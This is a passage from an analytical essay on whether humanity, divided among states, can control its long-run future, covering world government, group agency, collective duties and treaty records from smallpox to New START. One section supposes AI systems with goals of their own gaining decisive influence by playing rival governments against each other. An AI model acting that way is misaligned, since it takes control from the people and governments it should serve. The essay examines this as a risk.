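Craig replies to Kant that the alternative to world government was less dangerous in the eighteenth century, when wars could not wipe out humanity. He adds that a world government would have no foreign enemies, which rulers have often used to justify conscription, heavy taxes and the suppression of dissent. But rulers can find enemies at home too. If Bostrom is right about what it would take to survive a black ball, a world government would even have a good reason to watch everyone.

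Deudney proposes limiting the government's powers from the start, with a union that would control only the most dangerous weapons. Several separate authorities would have to agree before anyone could use them. Such a union would be of little use to a tyrant. It would also have no power over most of the choices that shape the long-run future, so it would provide little beyond control as prevention.

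Morgenthau worried more about civil war. He cited research by Quincy Wright, who had counted 278 wars between 1480 and 1941, 28% of them civil wars. A common government had not prevented those. The philosopher John Rawls later predicted that a world government would be either a global despotism or a fragile empire with frequent civil strife. Wright's figures don't show that a world state would be more violent than anarchy, since nearly three-quarters of the wars were not civil wars. The danger would depend largely on who had nuclear weapons. Rebels would have to build their own if all arsenals had been destroyed, but if the world government had kept an arsenal and its forces split, both sides might have nuclear weapons from the start.

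The philosopher W. Julian Korab-Karpowicz argues that a world state is neither necessary nor desirable. He thinks there is an alternative to both lawless anarchy and universal empire in the society of states that Bull described, which is most fully expressed in the United Nations. He blames the Security Council's inability to act on differences between the great powers, which diplomacy can reduce, as it did at the end of the Cold War. He thinks the United States did much to reverse this progress by fighting in Afghanistan and Iraq without the Council's authorisation, and that other countries followed its example. He also values separate states because he believes, as John Stuart Mill did, that Europe progressed thanks to the diversity of its peoples.

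An advocate of a world state could cite the same wars as evidence that one is needed. If great powers can ignore the United Nations when they like, its rules hold only as long as those powers are willing to follow them. Wendt considers such violence by great powers the key problem with any arrangement short of a world state. But governments that won't obey the United Nations Charter are even less likely to create an authority that could force them to.

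### Whose choice would it be?

A world government could choose the future without giving humanity any say. If a dictator conquered the world, one person would have control as choice and everyone else would have less than before. Even a well-meaning world government might put its own interests first. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Waltz expected it to pursue its interests at the expense of the states beneath it, much as national governments pursue theirs.

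Elections would help, though less than they do within a country. In a world parliament of 800 seats, each member would represent about ten million people. If every vote counted equally, Americans would have about 4% of the votes and Chinese citizens about 17%, so the rest of the world could outvote either country on matters that country now decides for itself. The great powers might insist on extra votes in return for joining, but then they would make most of the choices.

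Wendt accepts that voters would have little influence over such a distant government, but he compares this with the influence they have now. Civilians killed by a foreign army had no vote in the country that sent it. A small say in a world parliament could be better than none for people in weak states, though it could be a loss for citizens of a powerful democracy.

Assadi's definition of a chosen future can count a bargain between a few dominant governments as humanity's choice. A more demanding test is whether ordinary people could later change a world government's course. A democratic world government would have to be strong enough to defeat any rebellion, yet its leaders would have to leave office when they lost an election. Many national governments manage this. When one fails, its people can sometimes get help from abroad, but the citizens of a world state would have to restore democracy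 on their own.

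## Whether humanity must be a single agent to control its future

A strict critic might say that humanity can control its future only under a world government, which could make decisions for everyone. On this view, only an agent can choose, and humanity is not an agent, so it chooses nothing, however well states cooperate. Premise 3 of the objection from anarchy is less strict, because it allows for states that decide together. Which version is right depends on what an agent is and whether several agents can make a choice together without becoming a single agent.

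### What makes a group an agent

A group agent is a collective with its own reasonably coherent beliefs and aims, and the means to act on them. The best-known account of such groups is *Group Agency* (2011), by the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit. As *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (Pauer-Studer 2016) explains, List and Pettit hold that any agent must represent how things are, have motivations about how things should be, and be able to process both and act on them. A person who believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants some and goes to get it meets all three conditions. So does a company that forecasts its sales, sets a profit target and has staff who carry out its plans.

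Christian List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, adds a test for whether a group really has beliefs and aims of its own. A group passes if we cannot make sense of its behaviour without treating it as an agent. Economists explain what firms do by assuming that firms seek profit, and realists explain what states do in much the same way. Treating the pedestrians on a street as one agent, by contrast, does not help explain what they do.

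Humanity's quarrels are not enough to show that it isn't an agent, since states and parties have bitter internal struggles and still act. But cooperation isn't enough to make a group an agent. When workers strike or villagers provide something for the whole village, List thinks the individuals are still the ones acting. This is a problem for the strict view that humanity must be a single agent to control its future, because people who cooperate can choose an outcome together without being one agent. If two neighbours agree to build a fence and split the cost, it would be odd to deny that they have chosen to have a fence just because they are not an organisation.

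### Humanity, the General Assembly and the Security Council

Humanity fails the test because no procedure combines people's beliefs and aims into a single set that humanity acts on. In 1992 governments agreed on a treaty to prevent dangerous climate change. An observer who treated humanity as an agent with that aim and the beliefs of climate scientists would have expected emissions to fall, but they rose for decades. Treating states, companies and households as separate agents pursuing their own interests explains the rise much better.

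The United Nations General Assembly comes closer to being a group agent, and probably is one. Each of its 193 member states has one vote, and its resolutions state what a majority believes and wants. The Assembly can act on these views within the United Nations, for example by approving the budget, but outside it can mostly only make recommendations. In March 2022, 141 states voted to demand that Russia withdraw its forces from Ukraine, but Russia kept them there.

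The Security Council has more power, since it can legally bind most states, but scholars disagree about whether it is an agent. Chris Brown, a scholar of international relations, argues in *Moral Agency and International Society* (2001) that no body has the legal right to act for international society as a whole, the way a club's committee can speak for its members. He also doubts that the Council makes collective judgments. In his view, its authorisations reflect its members' political calculations, and the veto leaves it unable to act much of the time.

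Stephanie Collins, in *Collective Responsibility and International Relations*, replies that a group can be an agent even if its members bargain selfishly and it depends on them. Her conditions are easier to meet than List and Pettit's. The members must commit to a common procedure, the procedure must work differently from the way any one member decides, and the members must carry out the results. Five friends at a beach who talk until they agree on lunch are an agent by this standard. They may end up with pizza that none of them wanted, because each misjudged what the others would like. Similarly, no single state can decide what the Security Council does, even if it can block what it opposes.

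Collins argues persuasively that the Council is an agent, but that isn't enough for it to make decisions for humanity. Any one of five members can block it, so it cannot settle an arms race between two of them. Collins agrees with Brown that no body acts for the society of states, but her reason is different. She thinks the society of states is not an agent, and that nobody can act on behalf of something that isn't one. The second claim seems too strong, because trustees can manage money for grandchildren who do not exist yet. A body could in principle act for humanity in the same way, if people had reason to accept it as a trustee.

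None of these accounts makes it impossible for humanity to become an agent. Group agents can be members of larger ones, as the United States is of the Security Council. In *Can there be a global demos?*, List and Koenig-Archibugi (2009) ask whether the world's people could form a demos, meaning a people capable of governing itself. Their criterion is whether a collection of people could organise itself democratically so as to function like a state, rather than whether it has the shared identity or interests that many writers look for. They argue that the whole world could in principle meet this criterion, and suggest that discussion across borders could help bring this about.

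### Three blocs vote on a ban

Even a group with a fair voting procedure can fail to form a coherent view. Suppose three blocs of states are considering a ban on a new technology. They agree to adopt it if, and only if, the technology is dangerous and a ban can be verified, meaning that each bloc can check whether the others are complying. They vote as follows:

| | Is the technology dangerous? | Can a ban be verified? | Adopt the ban? |
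|---|---|---|---|
| **Bloc A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Bloc B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Bloc C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each bloc is consistent, but the majority is inconsistent because it accepts both conditions for a ban and rejects the ban. List and Pettit call this the discursive dilemma. The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager first described it in courts, where most judges may agree that a contract forbade an action, and most that the defendant did it, yet most find the defendant not liable.

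A cleverer way of counting votes would not remove the difficulty. List and Pettit rely on a theorem that no method of combining judgments on connected questions like these can meet four conditions at once:

- **Universal domain.** The method works for any combination of views, as long as each member's own views are consistent and complete.
- **Collective rationality.** The group's views are always consistent and complete too.
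- **Anonymity.** Every member's views have equal weight.
- **Systematicity.** The group's answer to each question depends only on what members think about that question, and in the same way for every question.

Majority voting on each question meets every condition except collective rationality. List and Pettit think the best solution is to give up systematicity, so that the answers to some questions can determine the answers to others. Pauer-Studer describes several ways to do this, and the three blocs would get different results from them.

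In a premise-based procedure, the blocs vote only on the two conditions and accept whatever follows. They adopt the ban, although only A supports it. In a conclusion-based procedure, they vote only on the ban, reject it and take no official position on why. They could also take the questions in a fixed order and let earlier answers settle later ones. If they vote on danger and then on the ban, they have to conclude that a ban cannot be verified, although a majority believes it can. If they start with verification instead, they have to conclude that the technology is safe, which a majority also disbelieves.

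Another option is to have different blocs assess different conditions. If B assesses the danger and C assesses verification, both answer yes, and the blocs adopt a ban that B and C both oppose. A group can even adopt a ban that every member opposes. Suppose a ban must also be affordable, and A doubts that it is, while B and C do not. Each bloc now opposes the ban for a different reason, but two of the three accept each condition, so a premise-based vote adopts it.

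Voters may also be dishonest. In the original example, B could defeat the ban under the premise-based procedure by denying that the technology is dangerous. The group would then officially believe something that two of its three members think is false.

So the same opinions can produce a ban or no ban, and there may be no fact about what humanity wants until people agree on how to decide. This makes it difficult to speak of humanity's will, but anarchy does not cause the problem. Judges in a national court face the same dilemma, and so would members of a world parliament. Anarchy matters after a ban passes, because nobody can make B and C comply with a ban they voted against.

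Treaties usually avoid this by binding only the states that consent. If the blocs adopted only views that all three shared, they would never contradict themselves, but in this example they agree on none of the questions, so they would have no ban and no position on the danger. Requiring unanimity therefore keeps the group's views consistent but can leave questions undecided, and it favours whatever happens when nobody acts.

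Pauer-Studer objects that List and Pettit put too much weight on such procedures. A robot's agency may consist entirely of its program, but a group must have a reason to pick one procedure over another, and she thinks that reason comes from the group's principles and its understanding of its purpose. A court, for example, has to give reasons for its verdicts, which favours voting on the premises. She concludes that a group must already be an agent before it can judge which procedure suits it. If so, a voting formula would not by itself make humanity an agent, much as Morgenthau thought a world state needed an underlying community. But her point also makes it unclear how any group could become an agent.

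### Can humanity have duties?

Philosophers have discussed that puzzle mainly in a debate about duties. The debate bears on control because of the principle that "ought implies can". If humanity has a duty to prevent a catastrophe, it must in some sense be able to prevent it.

Politicians often speak as if it did. Toni Erskine, in *Coalitions of the Willing and Responsibilities to Protect* (2014), quotes a United Nations secretary-general, Ban Ki-moon, as saying that the international community had a moral responsibility to stop the bloodshed in Syria. She thinks such statements can do harm, because they assign the work to something that cannot do it and make it harder to find out afterwards who failed. In her account, an institution can bear duties if it has:

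1. an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities
2. a way of reaching decisions that may differ from its members' own positions
3. the means to turn those decisions into action
4. an identity that lasts over time
5. a conception of itself as a unit.

Most states may qualify as moral agents, and so may the United Nations, although Erskine's earlier article *Blood on the UN's hands* (2004) urges caution about treating it as one. The "international community" does not easily meet these conditions. Erskine argues that when the United Nations cannot or will not act, individual states may have a duty to form a temporary coalition that can.

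Such a coalition has to authorise itself, so it is doubtful that it represents everyone else. Brown argues in *Moral Agency and International Society* that NATO could plausibly represent the wider society of states in Kosovo in 1999 because its members shared democratic values. The more varied coalition in the Gulf War of 1991 could only restore the situation that had existed before Iraq invaded Kuwait. But Russia and China opposed the Kosovo campaign. Closer agreement among a coalition's members may help it act while making it less representative of humanity.

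Bill Wringe, in *Global Obligations and the Agency Objection* (2010), argues that humanity can have duties without being an agent. He distinguishes whoever has a duty from whoever must respond to it. If young children have to keep their voices down at the theatre, the demand is addressed to their parents, who must keep them quiet. Similarly, if humanity has a duty, the demand is addressed to individual people, who must organise themselves to fulfil it. Wringe gives the example of Germany in 1945, when no individual could put Nazi leaders on trial and there was no German state to do it, but Germans could help to create a state with courts.

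Collins rejects the related argument that a group has a duty to become an agent if it can. Collins argues that becoming an agent is either an action, which the group could perform only if it were already an agent, or something that merely happens to the group, for which it can hardly be responsible. Wringe answers that the founders of a company create a new agent through their own acts, so the company doesn't have to exist beforehand to create itself. He seems right, since otherwise no group agent could ever have come into existence. His answer also resolves the puzzle that Pauer-Studer's argument raises, because states could establish a common body for their own reasons and let it develop its principles later.

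It is less clear in what sense humanity *can* do things before it has organised itself. The philosopher Holly Lawford-Smith holds that an entity can do something, in the sense that matters for duties, only if it can try and would probably succeed if it tried, and that only agents can try. Wringe (2018) replies in *Global Obligations, Collective Capacities, and 'Ought Implies Can'* that people who are not a group agent can sometimes do together what none of them could do alone. He imagines an overloaded boat sinking near the shore. If enough of the swimmers on board jump out, the crew can bring the other passengers to land. The swimmers cannot excuse themselves by saying they had no time to form an organisation.

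Lawford-Smith considers a harder case, the German army in 1940. She argues that the soldiers could not have overthrown Hitler because they had good reason to distrust one another and so could not coordinate. Wringe thinks that in one sense they could have, because they would have succeeded if each had tried in the right way. In *What Can We Do?* (2025), Wringe argues that people may rightly feel a kind of collective regret about a harm that no existing agent could have prevented, as long as they could have formed an agent that would have prevented it.

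Wringe's sense of "can" may be enough for duties, but it is too weak for control, which requires some assurance that people will do what they could do together. States that fear each other resemble the soldiers more than the swimmers, because a soldier who rebels alone may be shot, whereas a swimmer can see what to do and is safe after jumping. In the prisoner's dilemma, both suspects can keep quiet in Wringe's sense, yet both talk. One of Wringe's own examples involves opponents. In 2017 the British party leaders Theresa May and Jeremy Corbyn could together make the general election close, though neither had to cooperate with the other and each would presumably have preferred to win easily.

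### Steering without a single chooser

Humanity could have that assurance without making every decision centrally. In *On the emergence of history's reins*, another version of their essay on the Choice Transition, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas write that deliberate steering "needn't mean a single chooser". They describe a world in which many people with different preferences see problems coming and agree on how to avoid them, but make most decisions separately. Factions would still compete, but they would at least avoid coordination failures that push the world in directions nobody wants. A liberal democracy with well-informed voters could fit this description.

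Humanity might need common decisions on only a few subjects, much as a country's drivers all keep to the same side of the road though nobody chooses where all the cars will go. List and Koenig-Archibugi note that a demos can be specific to an issue, so that people govern themselves together on climate, say, and separately on schools. It is still harder for many agents to control the future than for one. As *On the emergence of history's reins* points out, they must reconcile different preferences and also foresee how their own rivalries will develop.

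The strict critic could answer that states which follow a common procedure and carry out its results have in effect become a group agent. By Collins's standard, they often would have. But five friends choosing lunch also meet that standard, so the claim that only an agent can choose is no longer an objection to cooperation between states. If the critic requires a more unified agent, such as a world state, the fence is a counterexample, because two neighbours can choose it without being unified in that way. Premise 3 therefore rightly allows for states that decide together.

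### Does divided influence count as control?

Katja Grace, a researcher on the future of AI, suggested another answer to the objection in 2014, during an online discussion of Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Another participant had asked why anyone thought humanity was in control, given that central planning had lost so much ground in the 1980s. Grace replied that central planning was irrelevant because humans make the decisions with or without it, though how many of them decide and who decides what will differ.

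Grace pictured the world as a collection of people pursuing goals, with different amounts of influence and a lot of noise interfering with their efforts. In this picture, humans can lose control in two ways. Noise may swamp their efforts, so that most of what happens is an unintended consequence, or their share of all the goal-directed effort in the world may become very small. Similarly, people can lose control of their lives by being disorganised or by selling their time to an employer. Grace conceded that humans already lack control in the first sense, but thought they could still lose it in the second.

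This account treats control as a share of influence, and it explains how AI could take something from people who never chose their common future. But it is doubtful that influence divided among rivals deserves to be called control. In an arms race, humans have all the influence, but each side's spending cancels the other's, and both end up poorer and no safer, which neither was aiming for.

A group with a large share of influence may also decide little if its members oppose each other. Suppose a parliament has 100 seats, two rival parties hold 48 each, and a small party holds 4. If the rivals always vote against each other, the small party decides every vote. AI systems with goals of their own might similarly decide a great deal by siding with one government and then another, even while humans still supplied most of the effort. So although anarchy doesn't reduce humanity's share of influence,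 it can make a small loss of that share much more serious.

It is also unclear whose influence counts as human. List suggests that group agency can be seen as a special case of artificial intelligence, because companies and states are goal-directed agents distinct from any human being. They can do things that none of their members want, like the three blocs that adopt a ban they all oppose. If their goals are not human goals, humans may already have lost much of their share of influence. But List and Pettit hold that a group's attitudes depend on what its members contribute. People write a government's plans and carry them out, and sometimes refuse to, so it is reasonable to count a government's influence as largely human today. That would be harder to say of the mixed bodies that *On the emergence of history's reins* imagines, in which AI systems do the planning and people make only some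 of the judgments.

Grace's view still has some merit. Rivals disagree about who should rule and who should be rich, but nearly all need food, breathable air and a tolerable climate, and most want their children to live. Two hostile governments will both try to protect their harvests, so their efforts on such matters mostly support each other. AI systems would not necessarily want any of these things. Even divided human influence therefore gives people some protection that they would lose if the influence passed to something without human needs. "Human influence" is still the better name for it, because the protection is unreliable and two governments can destroy their harvests in a war that neither wanted.

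### Which warnings about AI the objection damages

The objection is strongest against versions of the second species argument that claim humanity now chooses its long-run future and AI would take this choice away. Those versions are mistaken, because no existing body makes such a choice and states have no procedure for making it together.

But "humans control their future" can also be a claim about each person. Wringe distinguishes duties that fall on everyone together from duties that fall on each person, and the same distinction applies to control. Garfinkel's worry that people could lose influence over their own lives is about each person, so the objection does not refute it.

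Ngo's argument also does not require humanity to be an agent, because it is about AIs gaining control. In *AGI safety from first principles*, he borrows an illustration from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which people receive a message from space saying that aliens will land sometime in the next century. People might doubt the message or the aliens' hostility, but they would still have good reason to prepare. Preparing would be harder without a world government, but the landing would matter no less.

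The warning that humanity could lose its potential to choose also still holds, as long as that potential is real. List and Koenig-Archibugi give some reason to think it is, though showing that the world's people could organise themselves falls well short of showing that they will. The version of the warning about influence holds too, for the reasons Grace gives, and the division between states makes it more worrying.

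The remaining case is control as prevention. Whether humanity has this kind of control depends on how often states manage to stop what nearly all of them reject, and conceptual argument cannot settle that. If they can rarely do it, they would lose little if AI made it impossible. If they have done it fairly often, they have a kind of control worth keeping, and the objection fails against any warning that AI could take it away.

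## What states have managed to coordinate on so far

States have eradicated smallpox and almost stopped making the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But they have negotiated about the climate for more than thirty years while emissions kept rising, and they have never put nuclear weapons under common control. These outcomes depended more on what states had to give up and whether they could check each other's compliance than on how much was at stake.

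### Smallpox and the ozone layer

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against it in 1958, and the United Nations' World Health Organization (WHO) agreed the following year. The campaign received little money until 1967, when the disease was still infecting 10 to 15 million people a year in about thirty countries. An American doctor, D. A. Henderson, then led a larger campaign that relied heavily on Soviet vaccine. His teams found they could stop an outbreak without vaccinating everyone, by finding each patient and vaccinating the people nearby. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977, and the WHO declared the disease eradicated in 1980.

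No treaty obliged countries to join the campaign to eradicate smallpox, and nobody could punish one that refused. Every infected country had to succeed, because the virus could spread again from any of them. But the campaign cost only about $300 million, and everyone gained from it. Rich countries without smallpox were still paying to vaccinate their people against imported cases. They could safely stop only when the disease was gone everywhere, so helping poorer countries was in their interest. Progress was also easy to check, since the virus infects only humans and causes a rash that most people can recognise.

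Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were common in refrigerators and spray cans when scientists found that they destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, an article on conservation, 24 countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to cut CFCs, and every member of the United Nations later ratified it. Developed countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010. *Lessons for COP30*, an article critical of most environmental treaties, puts the overall cut in ozone-depleting substances at 98%.

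The main producers had good reasons to agree. American officials estimated that the United States would gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country cut them, mostly because fewer Americans would get skin cancer. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, expected to sell the substitutes.

Some countries had less to gain than others from the Montreal Protocol, so it restricts trade in CFCs with countries that haven't joined. A rule like this can make joining attractive once enough others have joined. For example, if staying out saves a country 4 units but costs it 1 unit of trade for every tenth of the world market inside the agreement, the country does better by joining only once more than 40% of the market is inside. Since the early 1990s, rich members have also paid into a fund that helps poorer members with their costs.

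Cheating on the Montreal Protocol's ban on CFCs is hard to hide because the chemicals stay in the air for decades. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one CFC had been rising for several years, and other researchers soon traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell.

### Climate agreements

In the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, industrialised countries promised to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level, on average, between 2008 and 2012. The United States signed but never ratified it, and China and India had no targets. A country that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall, plus 30%, in the next period. Canada was on course to miss its target by a wide margin and announced in 2011 that it was withdrawing, so it never faced the penalty.

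The 2015 Paris Agreement attracted nearly every state by letting each government set its own emissions target. Governments must report their progress, but nobody can penalise them for missing their targets. The United States has left twice, most recently in January 2026.

Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60% above their 1990 level, though they might have been higher without international climate agreements. Since 2015, forecasts of warming by 2100 have fallen from well over 3°C to a little under 3°C, partly because solar panels and batteries have become cheaper.

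Governments can estimate emissions fairly well from the fuel that each country burns, so verification isn't the main obstacle. But fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and replacing them costs far more than replacing CFCs did. Each country also pays for its own cuts and gets only a small part of the benefit. Trade penalties worked for CFCs, but to work for fossil fuels they would have to cover a large share of international trade. The European Union took a first step in 2026, when it began charging for the carbon emitted in making imported steel, cement and a few other goods.

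### The Baruch Plan

In mid-1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and it had about half a dozen. Earlier that year the State Department had asked a group of experts, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, how the world could control atomic energy. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) explains that the group didn't think inspections would be enough, because a country with its own uranium plants could switch them from making fuel to making bombs. The experts wanted a United Nations authority to own the world's uranium and run every dangerous plant. It would spread these plants among several countries, so that none would have a great advantage if the arrangement collapsed. The United States would hand over its bombs in the last stage.

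Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the plan to the United Nations in June 1946, made important changes to it. He wanted swift punishment for any country that broke the rules, possibly including atomic attack, and he wanted to stop the permanent members of the Security Council from vetoing that punishment. He also left mining to private industry and asked for a survey of Soviet uranium first. The United States could have learned where the uranium was and then abandoned the plan, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, the American secretary of commerce, complained that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining cards, its uranium and the secrecy of its atomic research, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue.

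Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a proposal that reversed the order. Every state would renounce atomic weapons, destroy existing ones within three months, and punish its own violators. According to OSTI's *International Control*, an official American history, he wanted to consider enforcement only once the ban was in effect. The United States would have had to disarm without being able to check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb.

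Moscow had several reasons to refuse Baruch's plan. It had made the veto one of its conditions for joining the United Nations, and it could count on only one other vote, Poland's, on the twelve-member commission discussing the plan. Bertrand Goldschmidt, who advised the French delegation, recalls that inspections were an even bigger difficulty. Soviet leaders relied on keeping the locations of their factories secret as protection against an American atomic attack. Inspectors thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have found targets for American bombers. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine any form of monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without seeming to threaten the Soviet Union's existence.

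Stalin also wanted a bomb, and in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build one. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes cables from November 1946 in which he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection. The proposal helped answer American criticism, so his approval doesn't prove that he wanted an agreement. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb. On 30 December 1946, less than a week after the first Soviet reactor started up, ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's proposals, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The proposals went no further because the Soviet Union could veto them in the Security Council.

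Zaidi and Dafoe call the Baruch Plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning it had more than one sufficient cause. They think better negotiators probably would not have saved the plan, and that success would have required a very different situation, such as Stalin's death in 1945 or two powers of roughly equal strength. Craig goes further in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, claiming that the people who drafted the plan quietly intended it to clear the way for the American and Soviet atomic programmes. That seems wrong about Oppenheimer's group, who by all indications thought their scheme could work. It is more plausible about Baruch and his advisers, who supported international control only as long as their own country made no large concessions.

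In June 1947 the Soviet delegate, Gromyko, proposed that international inspectors regularly visit every country's uranium mines and atomic plants, which would stay in national hands. Goldschmidt, in *A forerunner of the NPT?*, remembers telling colleagues that the odds of an agreement had improved from one in ten thousand to perhaps one in fifty. But the Soviet Union still insisted that the ban on atomic weapons come first, and the Western majority rejected the offer in April 1948. Goldschmidt helped write the rejection, which called it "completely unrealistic" to expect any nation to renounce atomic weapons without an assurance that all others would be prevented from making them. He notes that by 1986, 127 countries had renounced them without that assurance.

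He doesn't believe that either power would have given up the bomb in 1948, but he wonders whether serious negotiations could have left the world with only two nuclear powers and small arsenals. That agreement would have been valuable, though much more modest than the one Baruch had proposed.

### Limiting the spread of nuclear weapons

The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970 and now has about 190 members. It lets five of them keep nuclear weapons but requires those five to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The others accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which dates from 1957. India, Israel and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and never joined. North Korea, which also has them, announced its withdrawal in 2003.

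The IAEA can discover cheating but can't punish it. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares five security agreements with AI in mind, when inspectors find a violation, the agency's 35-member board reports it to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a response. Thirteen of the board's seats go to countries with advanced atomic technology.

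Iran shows both the strength and the weakness of this arrangement. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, inspectors confirmed that Iran had broken the rules, and the Security Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed to strict limits and close monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left that deal in 2018, although the IAEA had found that Iran was complying, and Iran gradually stopped complying afterward. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

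In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped, but so did American power. In the 1970s the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to drop their weapons programmes, and it has promised to defend many allies that might otherwise have wanted their own bombs. More unusually, South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991. By then it no longer feared a Soviet-backed attack, and its white government was preparing to give up power.

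### Biological and chemical weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans the development and possession of germ weapons. Nearly every state belongs to it, but it has no inspectors. Members that suspect a violation can consult each other or complain to the Security Council.

The Soviet Union helped to draft the Biological Weapons Convention, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people, and the government blamed bad meat. The programme also prepared smallpox for use as a weapon, after Soviet vaccine had helped to rid the world of the disease. Western governments suspected violations, but learned the extent of the programme only when scientists defected from 1989 onwards. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation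 in 1992.

That was 17 years after the convention came into force. With a delay that long, the states in the earlier missile example would have to value next year's payoff at 96% or more of this year's for keeping the agreement to be worthwhile, and few governments are that patient. Inspections might have shortened the delay, though biological weapons are unusually easy to hide because the same equipment can grow germs for a vaccine or for a bomb. Wasil and colleagues note that the United States rejected a proposal for verification partly because inspectors might learn companies' secrets.

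The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 has inspectors who can visit any of its 193 members. They watched governments destroy about 70,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, and the United States was the last to finish, in 2023. Syria joined the convention in 2013 but kept using chemical weapons, and other members responded by suspending some of Syria's rights.

### American and Russian limits since New START

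An agreement between two countries can be much easier to reach than one between two hundred. The United States and the Soviet Union began limiting their long-range nuclear weapons in 1972, and Russia later took the Soviet Union's place. Their combined arsenals have fallen from about 70,000 warheads to a little over 10,000, although the end of the Cold War contributed as much to this as the treaties did. Each side checked the other by satellite and, under the START treaties, by inspection. Under START I, inspectors kept watch outside certain missile factories day and night. No court could enforce these agreements, but each side knew that if it cheated, the other could also start building again.

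New START, which took effect in 2011, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. It began to fail before it expired. Russia stopped inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both governments promised to respect the limits, but neither could still send inspectors to check the other's compliance.

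New START expired on 5 February 2026, and nothing has replaced it. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits in place, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026), a podcast recorded two days after the expiry, mentions a reported handshake deal that neither side would do anything drastic for six months. That period ended in August. *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in late September the Russian government was complaining that negotiations had still not begun.

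The presidents of the United States, Russia and China discussed nuclear risks in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They agreed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", but their declaration contains no reductions and no timetable for talks, according to Lotz's *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (2026). Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that Vladimir Putin described the declaration as unambitious and non-binding.

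China makes a new treaty harder to reach. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. According to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), this gives China less reason to accept limits. The three countries are unlikely to agree on either an equal ceiling, which would let China keep building until it caught up, or a freeze, which would leave it permanently behind.

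### Do treaties work on average?

A few famous cases may not be typical of treaties in general. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarise the broadest review of treaties' effects, which they and their colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022. They searched for every study that measured the effects of a treaty between more than two countries. They found 224, of which 82 gave enough detail for a meta-analysis, a statistical method of combining results. These covered 53 treaties.

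Researchers found that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. They found no significant effect, on average, for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea or security. They associated the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child with more child labour and other bad outcomes. According to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*, the Kyoto Protocol did less well than the trade and finance treaties.

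Outside trade and finance, the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed to help was enforcement, which the team defined as the power of a court, committee or other authority to impose a specific penalty. Procedures for complaints, oversight or transparency made no measurable difference. Poirier adds in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade treaties worked with or without such penalties, and that treaties seemed to work better when fewer countries negotiated them.

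These findings fit parts of the theory of repeated cooperation. Monitoring can prevent cheating only if somebody will respond to what it reveals. Trade partners can respond without a court, by raising their own tariffs. This kind of retaliation also kept the two superpowers to their missile limits, but the review's definition of enforcement leaves it out. A treaty that the team counted as having no enforcement may therefore have had some.

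The averages are also hard to interpret. To combine studies of very different subjects, the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its uncertainty. An estimate of 10 with an uncertainty of 10 has a Z of 1, while an estimate of 2 with an uncertainty of 1 has a Z of 2. Z indicates how confident researchers can be that a treaty had some effect, but a large Z doesn't necessarily mean a large effect. Finding no significant effect also doesn't prove that a treaty did nothing, especially where few good studies exist.

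### Would states have acted anyway?

Comparing a treaty's members with non-members can mislead about its effect, because states choose which treaties to join. Suppose 50 countries already plan to cut pollution by 20%, 50 others plan no cuts, and only those with plans to cut join a treaty. Members will then cut pollution by 20% and non-members won't cut it at all, even if the treaty changes nobody's behaviour.

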